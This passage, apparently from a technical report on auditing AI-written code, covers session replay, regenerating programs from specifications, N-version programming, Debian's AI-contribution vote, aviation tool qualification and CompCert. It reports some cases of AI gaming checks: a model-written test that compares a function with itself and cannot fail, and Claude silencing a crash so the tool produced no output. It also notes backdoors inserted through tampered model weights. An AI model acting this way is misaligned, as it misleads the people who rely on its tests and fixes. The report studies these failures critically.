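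A recorded session can also show whether a fix would have worked. *Chronicle* (Chawla and Koul, 2026) describes a trading agent that received a request for about $1,000 worth of stock and sold 1,000 shares, worth about $190,000. The paper's method, cut-point replay, takes the model's original instruction from the log and runs the new version of the trading tool on it. The new version limits the size of a sale, so it refuses the order. The method gave the right result for both the faulty and the corrected code in all six of the paper's incidents. But the incidents used simulated models, and Chawla and Koul wrote the faults, fixes and tests together, so this shows only that the method can work. Each recording also tests only one input, so new runs are needed to find out whether the model would make a different mistake next time.

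Records of human approval have a similar limit. A log can show that someone clicked "approve" but, as Zhao points out, not what that person understood. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (Jarmak, 2026) describes a reviewer who looks at a short list of changes with passing tests. The record may not show whether the reviewer saw the riskiest decisions.

### What the auditor needs from the team and the provider

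To replay a session, the team has to store the model's full answers and the tool results while the session runs, because it can't reliably recover either one later. It also has to keep the starting version of the repository and the software environment.

DiFR requires more from the auditor, who needs the model's weights, every token of the input and output, and the provider's exact sampling method. The input includes any hidden system prompt, and the output includes the model's reasoning, since both affect the scores of later tokens. Token-DiFR also requires the seed. The vLLM engine accepts one for each request, but many hosted models no longer do. Karvonen and colleagues did not test speculative decoding, a common way to speed up a server by having a small model propose tokens for the large one to check.

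At temperature zero, the auditor doesn't need the seed. But a dishonest provider could run the full model for requests at temperature zero and a cheaper one for all others.

An outside auditor therefore cannot use DiFR on Claude, GPT-6 or any other model whose weights are secret. The companies that run these models could apply it to their own servers, but an auditor would have to trust the results they report.

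## Rebuilding a program from its specification

The checks in the previous section all start from code the team has kept. Some engineers would instead keep only the specification, which describes what the program must do, and have an agent write the code again for every release. An audit of the old code would not apply to the new code, so supporters of this idea want reviewers to audit the specification instead.

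Rebuilding a program from its specification works only if all programs built from that specification behave the same way wherever it matters. Researchers tested this several times in 2026. Their results range from twenty correct programs out of twenty to libraries that passed about a third of their tests.

### Code as a build product

*Bootstrapping Coding Agents* (Monperrus, 2026) proposes that a team keep the specification on the main branch of its repository and fully review every change to it. The team would treat the generated code like compiled files and create it on demand. To fix a bug, the team would correct the specification and regenerate the program.

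The main attraction is that reviewers have less to read. Monperrus's example specification has 926 words, and he estimates that an engineer can read it in under five minutes. *AfterVibe* (Paltenghi and Chandra, 2026) makes a similar proposal because AI assistants now produce code faster than people can review it. In its data, from developers at one company, the average code change was about 42,000 characters long and its specification about 7,000.

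Monperrus cites two teams that already work partly this way. At OpenAI, three to seven engineers used Codex to build a million-line program in five months without writing any of it by hand, and they treated their documentation folder as the reference. StrongDM published a specification of about 34,900 words for its Attractor project, but no code.

The idea of generating a program from its specification is older than language models. Di Santi (2026), in *The Obsolescence of High-Level Code*, points to GeneXus, a development platform that generated programs in COBOL, Java or another language from users' descriptions of their data, business rules and reports. The users did not read the generated code. But GeneXus was deterministic and accepted only descriptions in its own formal structure, whereas a coding agent accepts ordinary language, which can be ambiguous, and may write a different program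 each time from the same description.

Whether a team can work like this depends on what it has written down. In his essay *The Deletion Test*, Chad Fowler (not the Martin Fowler quoted earlier) asks what a team would lose if it deleted its code. He says some teams would lose only time and computing power, but others, whose knowledge of the program exists only in the code, would discover that they don't know exactly what the program has to do or how to recognize a correct replacement.

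### An agent that rebuilt itself

Monperrus tried the idea on a coding agent, in three steps:

1. A language model wrote the 926-word specification. It covers the agent's command-line options, its handling of errors and longer conversations, and the loop in which it calls tools and reads the results.
2. Claude Code, running Anthropic's Sonnet 4.6, received the specification and the instruction "implement the spec in a single python file". It produced a working agent that needed no manual edits.
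3. The new agent received the same specification and the same instruction, and produced another agent.

If $F(s, a)$ is the program that agent $a$ writes from specification $s$, then

$$\text{agent}_0 = F(s, \text{Claude Code}), \qquad \text{agent}_1 = F(s, \text{agent}_0).$$

Monperrus checked both agents by hand and found that they met the specification. He compares the result to a compiler that can compile itself, and calls the agent a fixed point. The comparison is loose because a compiler that reaches a fixed point produces a binary identical to itself, which anyone can confirm by comparing hashes, whereas these two agents only passed one person's inspection. Most of the skill also comes from a language model that nobody rebuilt. The rebuilt file sends each task to that model and runs the tools it calls.

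This was one rebuild of one short program. Monperrus says that it is an open question whether the method works for specifications of 10,000 or 100,000 words, and that earlier or smaller models could not do it at all.

He also warns that the model now takes the place of the compiler in Thompson's attack. If someone tampers with its weights, the provider's servers or the machine where the agent runs, every program it writes could contain a back door that appears nowhere in the specification. Diverse double-compiling, the defense that works for compilers, does not carry over because it relies on two untampered compilers leading to the same file in the end. Two untampered models write different programs from the same specification, so a difference between their programs is not evidence of tampering.

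Monperrus recommends fixing the model version, running the generation in a controlled environment and recording the whole session. But such records cannot replace a code review, which is a serious problem for the proposal that reviewers read only the specification.

### How much the rebuilt programs differ

Paltenghi and Chandra studied 72 code changes that developers had made in conversation with an AI assistant. For each one, a language model read the conversation and the finished code and wrote a specification. A new agent, which had seen neither, received this specification and the repository as it stood before the change, and made the change again. The rebuilt code got a score out of 6:

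$$\text{score} = 3t + 2v + a$$

Here $t$ is the share of tests the code passed, and $v$ is the share of required behaviors that a model found in it. The last term, $a$, is 1 if another model judged that the code as a whole did what the developer wanted, and 0 otherwise.

The rebuilds scored 5.06 on average, and 54% passed all three checks. When the agent got only the summary that the developer had written for reviewers, the average was 4.23. One change concerned a tool that deletes leftover records when a customer's account closes. The developer's summary explained the idea well but did not mention that the tool reports a failed read and a failed deletion with different codes, or that it should skip an account only if both of its lists are empty. The program rebuilt from this summary merged the two kinds of failure, stopped when either list was empty, and did not compile. It scored 0.5, while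 the program rebuilt from the full specification scored 6.

The researchers ran every rebuild three times and compared the texts, using a measure of shared character sequences on which identical files score 1:

| Pair of rebuilds from one specification | Average similarity |
|---|---|
| Both passed | 0.888 |
| Both failed | 0.856 |
| One passed and one failed | 0.835 |

On a slightly different version of the measure, changes for unrelated tasks scored 0.18. The rebuilds are therefore very similar, though partly because the agents could copy a lot from the existing repository they worked in and from the specifications, which contained 39% of the distinctive names and values in the original code. When the researchers let the specifications include more of the code, the average score rose to 5.55.

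Rebuilds that failed were almost as similar to each other as rebuilds that passed. Paltenghi and Chandra conclude that a gap in a specification tends to lead separate agents to the same wrong program.

The scores probably overstate how good the rebuilds are. When the researchers removed about half of each correct change, the remainder still passed the check of required behaviors in 47% of cases and the tests in 42%. Rewriting specifications after a failure raised the average to 5.74, but some of that gain is luck, because the researchers kept the best of up to four attempts for each task.

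Di Santi's specifications were much stricter. One describes a program that prices an order with volume discounts and sales tax, and the other describes one that decides whether to allow an access request. GPT-5.6 Luna wrote each program ten times in LLVM's intermediate language, a low-level code that people rarely write by hand, without seeing its earlier versions. Each of the 20 versions passed more than 1,000 test cases.

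These specifications leave the model very few choices. The pricing specification contains the complete discount and tax tables and a rounding rule. An order of 100,050 cents gets a discount of 5%, or 5,002.5 cents. The rule is to round halves to the nearest even number, which gives 5,002, whereas rounding halves up would give 5,003. Without that rule, some of the ten programs might have charged a cent less than the others. Ten successes are also only modest evidence of reliability, because a model that failed 26% of the time would still succeed ten times in a row in about 5% of such experiments.

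A specification precise enough to rebuild a program from can be longer than the program. *Disposable Implementations* (Treude, 2026) describes an experiment in which Bartz-Beielstein deleted a 239-line module from a forecasting library and had Claude Opus 5.5 rebuild it three times from records of its purpose, design decisions, interface and tests. Each version passed all 37 checks. But the records had 805 lines, 453 of them test code, so a reviewer would have had more than three times as much to read as in the module itself.

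*The Code of Theseus* (Sas, Mitrović and colleagues, 2026) reports the weakest results. Language models wrote design documents for 29 Python libraries from the libraries' structure and project files. An agent then rebuilt each library from these documents, 30% of the tests, and the names that the tests import. When the only document was a statement of the library's purpose, the agent's code passed 33.7% of the hidden tests. With detailed requirements and a description of the architecture added, it passed 35.8%, a difference that could be due to chance. Across repeated runs with the same documents, the pass rate had a standard deviation of 12 percentage points.

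The agent used a small open model, ran out of steps in 69% of runs and passed only half of the tests it could see. The low scores are therefore weak evidence about what the best current models could do with the same documents. The finding that may hold up better is that the extra documents made the agent divide its code into modules more like the original's, although the program's behavior hardly changed. An auditor should not take a familiar structure as a sign that a rebuilt program behaves like the old one.

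### What disagreement reveals

Differences between rebuilds can help an auditor find gaps in the specification. Suppose the payment service's specification doesn't mention lowercase IBANs, and a fifth of all rebuilds accept them. Two random rebuilds then have a 32% chance of disagreeing about a lowercase IBAN, and a set of ten has an 89% chance of including both kinds. Someone who runs all ten on the same inputs will probably notice the gap, even if they hadn't thought about lowercase letters. Monperrus recommends a small version of this test, where two engineers or two models implement the same specification and the team compares the results.

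Valentin and colleagues worked out how much such disagreement proves. Let $\Pi_1$ and $\Pi_2$ be two programs that a model writes independently for task $d$, let $X$ be a random input and let $f$ be the correct function. They define the incoherence $I$ and the error $E$ as

$$I(d) = P\big(\Pi_1(X) \neq \Pi_2(X)\big), \qquad E(d) = P\big(\Pi_1(X) \neq f(X)\big).$$

If two programs give different outputs, at least one of them is wrong. The chance of a disagreement therefore cannot exceed the chance that the first is wrong plus the chance that the second is wrong:

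$$I(d) \le 2E(d)$$

An auditor who sees disagreement on 32% of lowercase inputs can conclude that the model gets at least 16% of them wrong, without knowing which answer is right. (If the service should refuse them, the true figure in this example is 20%.)

The researchers tested 16 models on two collections of short Python tasks. They had each model write ten programs per task and ran the programs on about 1,000 generated inputs. Ranking the models by how many tasks their programs disagreed on gave almost the same order as ranking them by correctness, with rank correlations of 0.92 and 0.94. Disagreement was a less reliable signal for individual tasks, appearing in 69% of the tasks with errors in one collection and 66% in the other.

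More programs and a higher temperature both helped, as these figures for GPT-4o on one collection show:

| Programs per task | Faulty tasks detected | | Temperature | Faulty tasks detected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 40% | | 0.2 | 54% |
| 10 | 72% | | 0.6 | 71% |
| 50 | 81% | | 1.0 | 81% |

The method needs a different seed for each program, so a team that fixes the seed for its records should vary the seed when testing a specification.

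The models date from 2025 or earlier and the tasks are easy, so the detection rates may not apply to current agents on larger programs. The inequality does not depend on the model, but it assumes that every input has one correct output, and real specifications often permit several. If two versions of the payment service word an error message differently, both may be correct, and someone on the team must decide whether the difference matters.

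### When every version makes the same mistake

Agreement between programs is much weaker evidence of correctness than disagreement is of error, because the programs may all contain the same mistake. When all ten programs for a task agreed, Valentin and colleagues still found an average error of 19% in one collection and 5% in the other, compared with 30% and 11% over all tasks.

Long before language models, engineers used N-version programming, in which several teams independently write a program from the same specification, and the system runs all the versions and takes a majority vote. The method is most useful if the versions fail on different inputs. In 1986 John Knight and Nancy Leveson had 27 programmers each write a program that decides whether to launch a missile interceptor, based on the positions of radar points. The versions failed on the same inputs much more often than they would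 have if their failures had been independent.

In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) repeated the experiment with the original specification. They combined five agent systems with 23 models and three programming languages, which gave 69 programs. Of these, 48 passed a screening test of 200 cases. The researchers ran the 48 on a million random inputs and counted a failure whenever any of the 241 output bits differed from a reference program's.

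To find out how many shared failures to expect by chance, let $p_i$ be the failure rate of version $i$. If the versions fail independently, the probabilities that no version fails on an input, and that exactly one does, are

$$P_0 = \prod_i (1 - p_i), \qquad P_1 = \sum_i p_i \prod_{j \neq i} (1 - p_j).$$

At least two versions then fail together with probability $1 - P_0 - P_1$. Multiplying this by a million gives the expected number of inputs:

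| Versions compared | Expected shared failures | Observed |
|---|---|---|
| All 48 | 115 | 429 |
| 18 in Python | 24 | 419 |
| 17 in Rust | 5 | 419 |
| 13 in Pascal | 3 | 419 |

One version failed on 10,469 inputs and accounts for about 85 of the 115 expected failures, so the first row understates the problem. Changing the language or the agent often made no difference to which inputs failed. In 81 pairs of programs written in different languages, both programs failed on exactly the same inputs.

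Most of the shared failures came from one geometrical mistake. Two of the launch conditions depend on whether three points fit inside a circle of a given radius. Many of the programs computed the circle that passes through all three points, which is sometimes much larger than the smallest circle that contains them. For example, a circle of radius 5 contains the points (0, 0), (10, 0) and (5, 1), but the circle that passes through all three has a radius of 13. If the given radius is 6, the points fit, but these programs give the opposite answer.

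Ron and colleagues write that most of the errors can be traced to weaknesses in the specification, but their own analysis supports this only in part. The specification was ambiguous about two conditions that involve angles. A program could compare either the angle with a limit or the rest of the full turn with a matching limit. The two comparisons are equivalent in exact arithmetic, but the specification's rule for comparing rounded numbers sometimes makes their results differ. The circle condition was clear, but the programs got it wrong, so a reviewer who read only the specification would have found nothing to correct there.

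Majority voting among three versions still reduced the average number of failed inputs, from 387 for a single version to 131 for a group. The worst single version failed 10,469 times and the worst group 419 times. Voting removes mistakes that only one of the three versions makes, but if two of them contain the circle mistake, they outvote the correct one.

An auditor can compare several rebuilds of a program from the same specification. If they behave differently, something needs attention. Even if they all behave the same way, the auditor still needs a check that doesn't come from the models that wrote them, such as test cases worked out by hand.

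### What a rebuild can lose

Treude describes how a rebuild could remove a safeguard without anyone noticing. After a failure in service, a programmer adds a few lines that control how a program retries failed transactions. Nobody documents the lines or writes a test for them. Months later an agent rebuilds the program from its specification, and the new version passes every test without the safeguard. In the payment service, the missing lines might be the ones that stop a retry from paying someone twice.

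It is hard to avoid such gaps in a specification written in ordinary language. A formal specification, written in logic, is unambiguous about what it covers. Agents fill the remaining gaps from habit, from the surrounding code or by chance. When a team keeps its code, each of these choices is made once and stays in the file, even if nobody notices it. An agent that rebuilds the program for every release can choose differently each time, and customers may have come to depend on the old behavior. For example, if a rebuild stopped accepting lowercase IBANs, a business that sends them that way would have its payments refused, even though nobody meant to change anything.

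Tests protect only the behavior they cover. Treude reports on a project in which agents replaced 86 connected services, about half a million lines of code, with a single new program. The team threw away its first set of generated tests because they checked nothing, and later ran the same tests on the old and new systems. Di Santi points out that a model can pass weak tests with a program that does something nobody wanted. He calls the accumulated faults in a team's specifications and tests "specification debt".

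Stored data is another difficulty. Di Santi's programs keep no data between requests, but a real payment service has years of records in a database. A rebuilt version might expect a different layout or lose the small decisions that keep old records readable, which Di Santi calls "regeneration amnesia". He suggests that the generator should also read the existing database and write the conversion steps, but he considers checking those steps an unsolved problem.

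Rebuilding a program also loses the benefit of earlier reviews. When a team edits its code, a reviewer can read the lines that changed and rely on past reviews for the rest, but after a rebuild any line may be new. Mehta's seven versions of one web application differed so much that comparing one with another would have been little easier than reading a new program. A rebuild also loses the evidence from use, since an auditor can infer little about new code from even five years without an incident in the old code.

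*Software Supply Chains are Dead* (2026) extends regeneration to the libraries a project uses. For 180 project-library pairs, an agent writes its own code for the functions the project needs, removes the library and reruns the project's tests. This protects the project if someone later hijacks the library, as happened with ssh-decorate. But many people use and examine a popular library, while perhaps nobody outside the team will look at the replacement. When someone publishes a fix for a flaw in the library, the team also has to work out whether its replacement has the same flaw.

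Supporters can answer that old code collects workarounds that nobody understands, and that a fresh version without them may be easier to check. But a team can also clean up the code it has. Treude cites an informal experiment in which an agent had to read 83% less text to make the same change after a 17,000-line file was tidied.

Regeneration looks most reasonable for small parts that store no data and have an exact specification, such as the price calculation. For a whole payment service, the team should at least keep each generated version and have someone review it before release. People can still make their changes in the specification.

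### Debian's debate on prompts as source

If the specification is the real source, a license that requires people to share source code might also cover prompts. The GNU General Public License defines source code as the preferred form of a work for modifying it. For an ordinary program, this stops a publisher from sharing only the binary. For generated code, the preferred form could be either the code or the prompt that produced it.

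Readers of the news site LWN argued about this in March 2026. A reader called excors thought the input to a coding agent was too tangled to be useful for this purpose, and compared sharing it to sharing a picture as a list of brush strokes. Another reader replied that vector graphics are lists of drawing commands, and that people edit them all the time. A third answered that drawing commands have a formal definition, but nothing defines what a language model will do with a changed prompt, so nobody can edit the prompt and predict the result.

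The third reader's point is about predictability, which even a perfectly deterministic server would not provide. For most generated programs today, the code is a better answer than the prompt, because people can read it, change one line and know roughly what will happen. The case for the prompt is stronger if a team edits only its specification, because that is then the form in which the team prefers to make changes.

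Debian's members more urgently needed to decide whether to accept generated code at all. In February, Lucas Nussbaum's *GR -- Allow AI-Assisted Contributions* set out a draft resolution that would have allowed it if contributors took full responsibility for their work, understood it well enough to defend it, and said when a significant part came from a tool. The project did not decide then, and by August its members had eight proposals to vote on. Debian's *General Resolution* (2026) includes one that would have banned such contributions through the project's Social Contract because of concerns about copyright, quality, community and ethics.

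According to Debian's *vote 002 results* (2026), 425 members voted, and the proposal "Responsible Use of Generative AI" won. Members preferred it to Nussbaum's conditions by 203 to 148 and to the ban by 287 to 115. The ban needed a three-to-one majority over "none of the above" but lost to it by 144 to 257.

The adopted text neither endorses nor prohibits AI tools. Under it, contributors are responsible for whatever they submit and should understand, review and test it. Disclosing AI use is encouraged but not required, and the text does not mention prompts as source. As Help Net Security's *Debian developers rejected an LLM ban and left disclosure voluntary* points out, reviewers and rebuilders still work from the changes to the code. In practice, Debian therefore treats the code as the source. The question may return, since Slashdot's *Debian Decides* quotes the winning proposal's author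 as wanting to revisit the decision "in two years or so".

An earlier proposal, Debian's *General Resolution* (2025), would have declared that a model does not meet the project's free software guidelines if its publisher withholds the training data or the training program, even if the license is free. Its proposer withdrew it before a vote.

The standard for reproducible builds could also define what a publisher of AI-generated software owes its users. A license could require the publisher to supply everything a user needs to recreate the program bit for bit. If the rule covered only compilation, the payment service's team could comply by publishing its code, lock file and build environment. If it also covered the writing of the code, the team would need to publish the session log, the seed, the server software and the model's weights, which nobody can do for Claude or GPT-6. The stricter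 rule would also be of little use to users, because someone who wants the service to accept lowercase IBANs needs a source file to edit, and repeating the original session exactly would only produce that file again.

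## Aircraft software: where the rules ask for deterministic tools

Debian leaves it to contributors to review and test the code they submit, however they wrote it. A company that makes software for an airliner must show a regulator evidence of those checks. Most companies follow DO-178C, a standard that the industry body RTCA published in 2011. *AMC 20-115D* (2017), guidance on flight software from the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA), says they may use another method if it gives equivalent safety.

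Aviation rules require a company to qualify a tool only if it relies on the tool's output without checking it. The rules therefore don't exclude language models whose output is checked, although critics sometimes argue that they do because the previous version of the standard let companies qualify only deterministic tools.

### How regulators approve flight software

A safety assessment first assigns the software a level, based on the worst failure it could cause. Higher levels have more objectives, and someone other than the author must check more of them.

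| Level | Worst effect of a failure | Objectives | Needing an independent check | Code that the tests must cover |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Catastrophic, such as a crash | 71 | 30 | Every condition in every decision |
| B | Hazardous | 69 | 18 | Every decision |
| C | Major | 62 | 5 | Every statement |
| D | Minor | 26 | 2 | No requirement |
| E | None | 0 | 0 | No requirement |

From Level C upward, engineers break the requirements down until a programmer can write code directly from them, and they record which requirement each piece of code implements. Level D requires much less. According to an order from the US regulator, the FAA (2003), the finished program has to meet its main requirements at this level, but nobody has to verify the source code.

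Suppose a flight computer may extend the flaps only if the pilot has selected them, the airspeed reading is valid and the speed is below 200 knots. In C, the function could be:

```c
bool flaps_allowed(bool selected, bool valid, float knots) {
    return selected && valid && knots < 200.0f;
}
```

The team writes tests from the requirements, then measures how much of the code they exercised. One test is enough to run the only statement. Covering the decision takes two, one that allows the flaps and one that refuses them. Level A also requires tests showing that each condition can change the result by itself, which takes four:

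| Selected | Valid reading | Below 200 knots | Flaps allowed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| No | Yes | Yes | No |
| Yes | No | Yes | No |
| Yes | Yes | No | No |

Measuring coverage helps find code that no requirement calls for. If the author had added a secret override, tests based on the requirements would probably never trigger it, and the team would have to explain the gap in coverage. But full coverage does not prove that the code is correct. If the author had written "at most 200" instead of "below 200", these four tests would still pass, because they only use speeds of 150 and 250 knots. The team also needs a test at exactly 200 knots to catch that error.

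### When a tool needs qualification

Qualification means that the regulator accepts a tool's results as evidence on a particular project. The FAA's order gives three questions for deciding whether a tool needs it:

1. Could the tool put an error into the flight software, or miss one that is already there?
2. Will its output go without any other verification?
3. Does it replace or automate a step that the standard requires?

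The tool needs qualification only if all three answers are yes. *FTP 1055 Rev 3*, an informational paper from the Forum for Aeronautical Software, applies the same principle to DO-178C. If a team verifies a tool's output independently of the tool, the tool needs no qualification, even when that output is source code.

For tools that do need it, DO-178C refers to a companion standard, DO-330, which has five levels of rigor. TQL-1 is the strictest:

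| What the tool could do | Level A | Level B | Level C | Level D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Put an error into the flight software | TQL-1 | TQL-2 | TQL-3 | TQL-4 |
| Miss an error, where the team also uses its result to drop other checks | TQL-4 | TQL-4 | TQL-5 | TQL-5 |
| Miss an error | TQL-5 | TQL-5 | TQL-5 | TQL-5 |

Tools that only look for errors face easier requirements because they can cause harm only if someone makes a mistake and the tool misses it.

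Qualifying a tool that writes code is expensive. Under the older standard, DO-178B, the tool's makers had to meet essentially the same objectives as the makers of the flight software. *Software Development Tools for Safety-Critical, Real-Time Systems Handbook* (Kornecki, 2007) reports finding only a handful of qualified development tools, although many unqualified ones had contributed to approved aircraft. Companies usually found it cheaper to check a tool's output than to qualify the tool. They did the same with compilers. A compiler was acceptable under DO-178B for a particular product once the team had verified that product.

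Qualification therefore concerns the last of the four audit questions, how the producer would behave if asked again. A regulator needs to know this before letting a company skip checks on future output. If the company checks every output, the regulator can judge the program instead.

### What "deterministic" means to a regulator

DO-178B, published in 1992, contained the sentence "Only deterministic tools may be qualified". Kornecki notes that it defined deterministic tools as those that always give the same output for the same input in the same environment.

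In its 2003 order, the FAA called this reading "often too restrictive". It preferred to count a tool as deterministic if the company could show that every output the tool might produce from a given input was correct. Its example was a program that turns diagrams into other files. The order of entries in the program's internal tables could change the output, and users could not control that order, but they could still establish that the output was correct.

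The FAA kept the strict reading of determinism only for generating the final executable that goes into the aircraft. A team could meet that requirement with a reproducible build from saved source code, whether a person or an AI wrote the code.

A later FAA order removed the chapter containing this interpretation. EASA's guidance on using DO-330 sets no separate condition about determinism. Hardware AI Review's *Why Hardware Certification Programs Are Starting to Demand AI Tool Qualification* argues that DO-330 still assumes determinism, because qualification tests rely on the same input producing the same output again. The practical concern is reasonable, since a passed test is weaker evidence about a tool whose output may differ next time.

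Language models also fail the FAA's looser test, because nobody can show that every program a model might write from a requirement is correct. Running the model on a deterministic server would satisfy the strict definition, but the company would still need evidence that the model handles new requirements correctly.

### One function written two ways

Suppose the flap function is Level A. In the first version, an engineer draws its logic as a diagram and a qualified code generator turns the diagram into C. In the second, a language model writes the C from detailed written requirements. The team's work would differ roughly as follows, though the regulator has to agree the details for each project:

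| Task | Qualified code generator | Language model |
|---|---|---|
| Qualify the tool | Required, at TQL-1 | Not required if the team verifies all output |
| Review the requirements and the diagram or design | Required | Required |
| Review the C code | Can skip what the qualification covers | Required, by someone other than the author |
| Link the code to its requirements | Can skip what the qualification covers | Required |
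| Test the compiled program on the flight computer | Required | Required |
| Measure test coverage | Required, possibly on the diagram | Required, on the code |

If the speed limit later changes to 190 knots, the first team can edit the diagram, generate new code and again skip the code review. The second team has to review everything the model changes, which is the whole function if the team has the model rewrite it.

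The second team should also be careful about using a model to write the tests. *Safety-Critical Software Process Assurance using LLMs* (Seres, 2025) gives an example of a generated test for a function that converts sensor readings into temperatures. The test compares the function's output with what the same function returns, so it can never fail, but it would still count toward coverage.

Archiving the tool could be a harder problem. According to Kornecki, DO-178B requires a company to identify the tools that produced its software, control their versions and be able to retrieve them. A company cannot retrieve a hosted model after the provider retires it, though a regulator might accept the saved code and a record of the session instead.

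### FORGE: three kinds of proof for model-written Java

Checking all of a model's output by hand takes up much of the time that the model saves. FORGE, which Wei, Zhu and colleagues (2026) presented in June 2026, automates part of the checking. It works in a loop:

1. Claude Opus 4.8 writes a control program in a restricted form of Java, working from a numbered list of requirements.
2. Conventional software translates the Java into mathematical models of the program.
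3. Three tools check the models. Dafny checks the conditions that must hold before and after each step. FDR4 checks that the program cannot get stuck or cycle internally forever. Isabelle checks a symbolic version for states with no way to continue and for broken internal rules.
4. FORGE turns any failure into an instruction for correcting the Java, and the model tries again.

The model may write different Java each time, but the translation is deterministic. The researchers ran the loop five times on each of three programs:

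| Program | Requirements | Lines of Java | Rounds until every check passed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ground robot that avoids obstacles | 23 | 221 | 2 |
| Safety controller for an underwater vehicle | 51 | 613 | 2 to 3 |
| Robot that searches for a chemical leak | 81 | 618 | 2 to 3 |

The model needed feedback from the three checkers to write a program that passed. All 15 runs with that feedback ended with a passing program. None of the 30 first attempts, written without feedback, passed. In another 15 runs, the model saw errors from compiling and translating its code but not from the checkers, and every final program failed at least one checker.

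The 30 failures do not mean that the model wrote 30 dangerous programs. All ten attempts at the ground robot contained a name that clashed with a reserved word, and all ten attempts at the chemical robot failed to compile. In another case, Isabelle rejected an empty final state that was harmless in the Java code, so the model had to add an idle step.

Code can also pass FORGE's checks without meeting its requirements. FORGE generates the Dafny conditions from the Java itself, and the model writes the record that links its code to the requirements. Wei and colleagues acknowledge that their requirements check can find a missing feature but not an incorrect one. If the model used the wrong distance for avoiding obstacles, the conditions could contain the same wrong number and the proof could still succeed. An early version of FORGE produced conditions that were always true, so the researchers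 added a check for such empty proofs.

Wei and colleagues describe their results as evidence toward certification, but none of the three programs was aircraft software. Nobody has qualified the translation software or proved that its models mean the same as the Java code. A company that used FORGE's proofs to replace reviews or tests would need to address this, and would also need independent review, validated requirements, version control and records of its development process. It would still have to run tests on the real flight computer, because the proofs cover models of the source code.

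### What the authorities have published

Aviation authorities said little in 2025 and 2026 about language models that write flight code. EASA has concentrated on AI that operates in aircraft or assists the people who run them. AIN's *EASA Opens First Artificial Intelligence Consultation* (2025) reports that EASA's first proposed rules cover AI assurance, human factors and ethics, and that a second proposal is due in 2026. Avionics and Testing Innovations' *EASA’s first regulatory proposal on Artificial Intelligence for Aviation* says the first proposal applies to supervised and unsupervised machine learning and leaves generative AI for later.

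EASA (2026) then asked for comments, by 12 August, on a draft concept paper that adds reinforcement learning, symbolic AI and advanced automation. The announcement does not mention model-written code. The agency may take up the subject separately, since Waller's *EASA Artificial Intelligence (AI) Roadmap* lists "Trustworthy AI tools" as a distinct strand of work for 2024 to 2027.

The FAA, NASA and the European Space Agency do not appear to have published specific rules for such code in these two years either. The clearest practical advice comes from Seres, whose company sells AI software for this market. He recommends treating a language model as an unqualified tool, keeping all its output traceable and tracking the review status of its suggestions. He considers qualification under DO-330 "currently not feasible" for language models.

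### The comparison with human programmers

Nondeterminism does not bar language models from safety-critical work, and the argument that it does confuses qualifying a tool with using one. DO-178C has never required programmers to produce identical code when they write a function a second time. Regulators approve the aircraft with a particular version of its software, based on evidence about that version, and a company can collect the same kinds of evidence for code that a model wrote.

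It is less certain that the same checks work as well on a model's mistakes. In *Explicate ’78*, Holloway and Graydon (2018) tried to reconstruct the reasoning behind DO-178C for NASA and the FAA. In many places they found no stated reason why meeting a set of objectives should be enough. Confidence in the standard presumably rests largely on its record with human teams, which may not carry over to code written by a model.

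The difference could matter in independent review. A second model may share the first one's blind spots, as it did with the circle mistake in the missile-interceptor experiment. Human programmers also make the same mistakes as each other, so this is not a reason to exclude models altogether. In *Culture Clashes*, Thomas and Wagner (2026) warn engineers against both relying too much on language models and rejecting them without good reason.

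A company could therefore let a model write the flap function today, as long as the company carried out every check DO-178C requires. To replace the code review with the model as well, the company would have to qualify the model for that job.

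## CompCert: a compiler proved to preserve meaning

Few programmers read the machine instructions their compiler produces. Some engineers expect people to stop reading source code too once language models write it, and they call the model a new kind of compiler. CompCert, a C compiler, is a good test of that comparison because its developers wrote down exactly what a compiler must do and proved that theirs does it. One step uses a method that they did not prove correct, but they made the step safe by checking its output every time. The same approach could work for a language model.

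### Are language models compilers?

Vivek Haldar's blog post *LLMs are compilers* compares a model that translates English into a language such as C++ to an ordinary compiler, which translates such a language into assembly code. *Large Language Models*, an academic paper by Marcondes, Almeida and Novais (2023), explores the same idea.

*But LLMs are not deterministic!* responds to the usual objection that compilers are deterministic and models are not. Haldar argues that engineers have always built reliable systems from unreliable parts. He thinks this is especially easy in programming, where a developer can run the generated code and see whether it works.

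Trail of Bits answers that a compiler has to preserve what the programmer meant, and gives an example of a model that did not. Vendetect, the firm's tool for finding copied code, crashed when a developer ran it. Claude attributed the crash to a recursive function (one that calls itself) and rewrote it as a loop. The tool then stopped crashing but no longer produced any output. The actual cause of the crash was two files whose names differed only in capitalization.

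Isaac Van Doren writes in his isaacvando.pages.dev post that programming languages differ from prompts in having defined meanings. Java, for example, has an 892-page specification, and if a compiled program departs from it, the compiler has a bug that someone can fix.

In *LLMs could be, but shouldn't be compilers*, alpaylan argues similarly that "many distinct programs can satisfy the same prompt" and that the model has to fill the gaps. One reader replied that they can trust a compiler's output without checking it because compilers are deterministic. Another reader called nondeterminism "basically a red herring".

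Eline (2026) points out in *Some Thoughts on the LLMs-as-compilers Analogy* that when someone reports a compiler bug, the developers can find the faulty lines, fix them and add a test to stop the bug from coming back, but nobody can yet do this with the weights of a language model.

A compiler deserves trust if the compiled program does what the source code means, which computer scientists call semantic preservation. Determinism alone is a poor reason to trust a compiler, since a faulty one could turn "below 200" in the flap function into "at most 200" every time. Van Doren's hypothetical compiler, which picks registers at random, preserves meaning without being deterministic.

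### What CompCert guarantees

*A formally verified compiler back-end* (Leroy, 2009) defines semantic preservation mathematically, starting from a program's observable behavior. This behavior includes whether the program finishes, runs forever or "goes wrong", for example by reading past the end of an array, and a record of its inputs and outputs. The notation $S \Downarrow B$ means that program $S$ can show behavior $B$.

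The simplest requirement would be that the source $S$ and the compiled program $C$ have exactly the same behaviors. This is too strict, partly because the C standard leaves some choices to the compiler, such as the order in which a program evaluates a function's arguments. An optimizing compiler may also remove a division whose result the program never uses. If the divisor is zero, the source goes wrong but the compiled program does not.

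Leroy therefore calls a source program safe if none of its possible behaviors goes wrong, and asks for the following:

$$\mathrm{Comp}(S) = \mathrm{OK}(C) \;\wedge\; \mathrm{Safe}(S) \;\Longrightarrow\; \forall B,\; (C \Downarrow B \Rightarrow S \Downarrow B)$$

In words, if CompCert successfully compiles a safe program, the compiled program can only do things that the source program allows.

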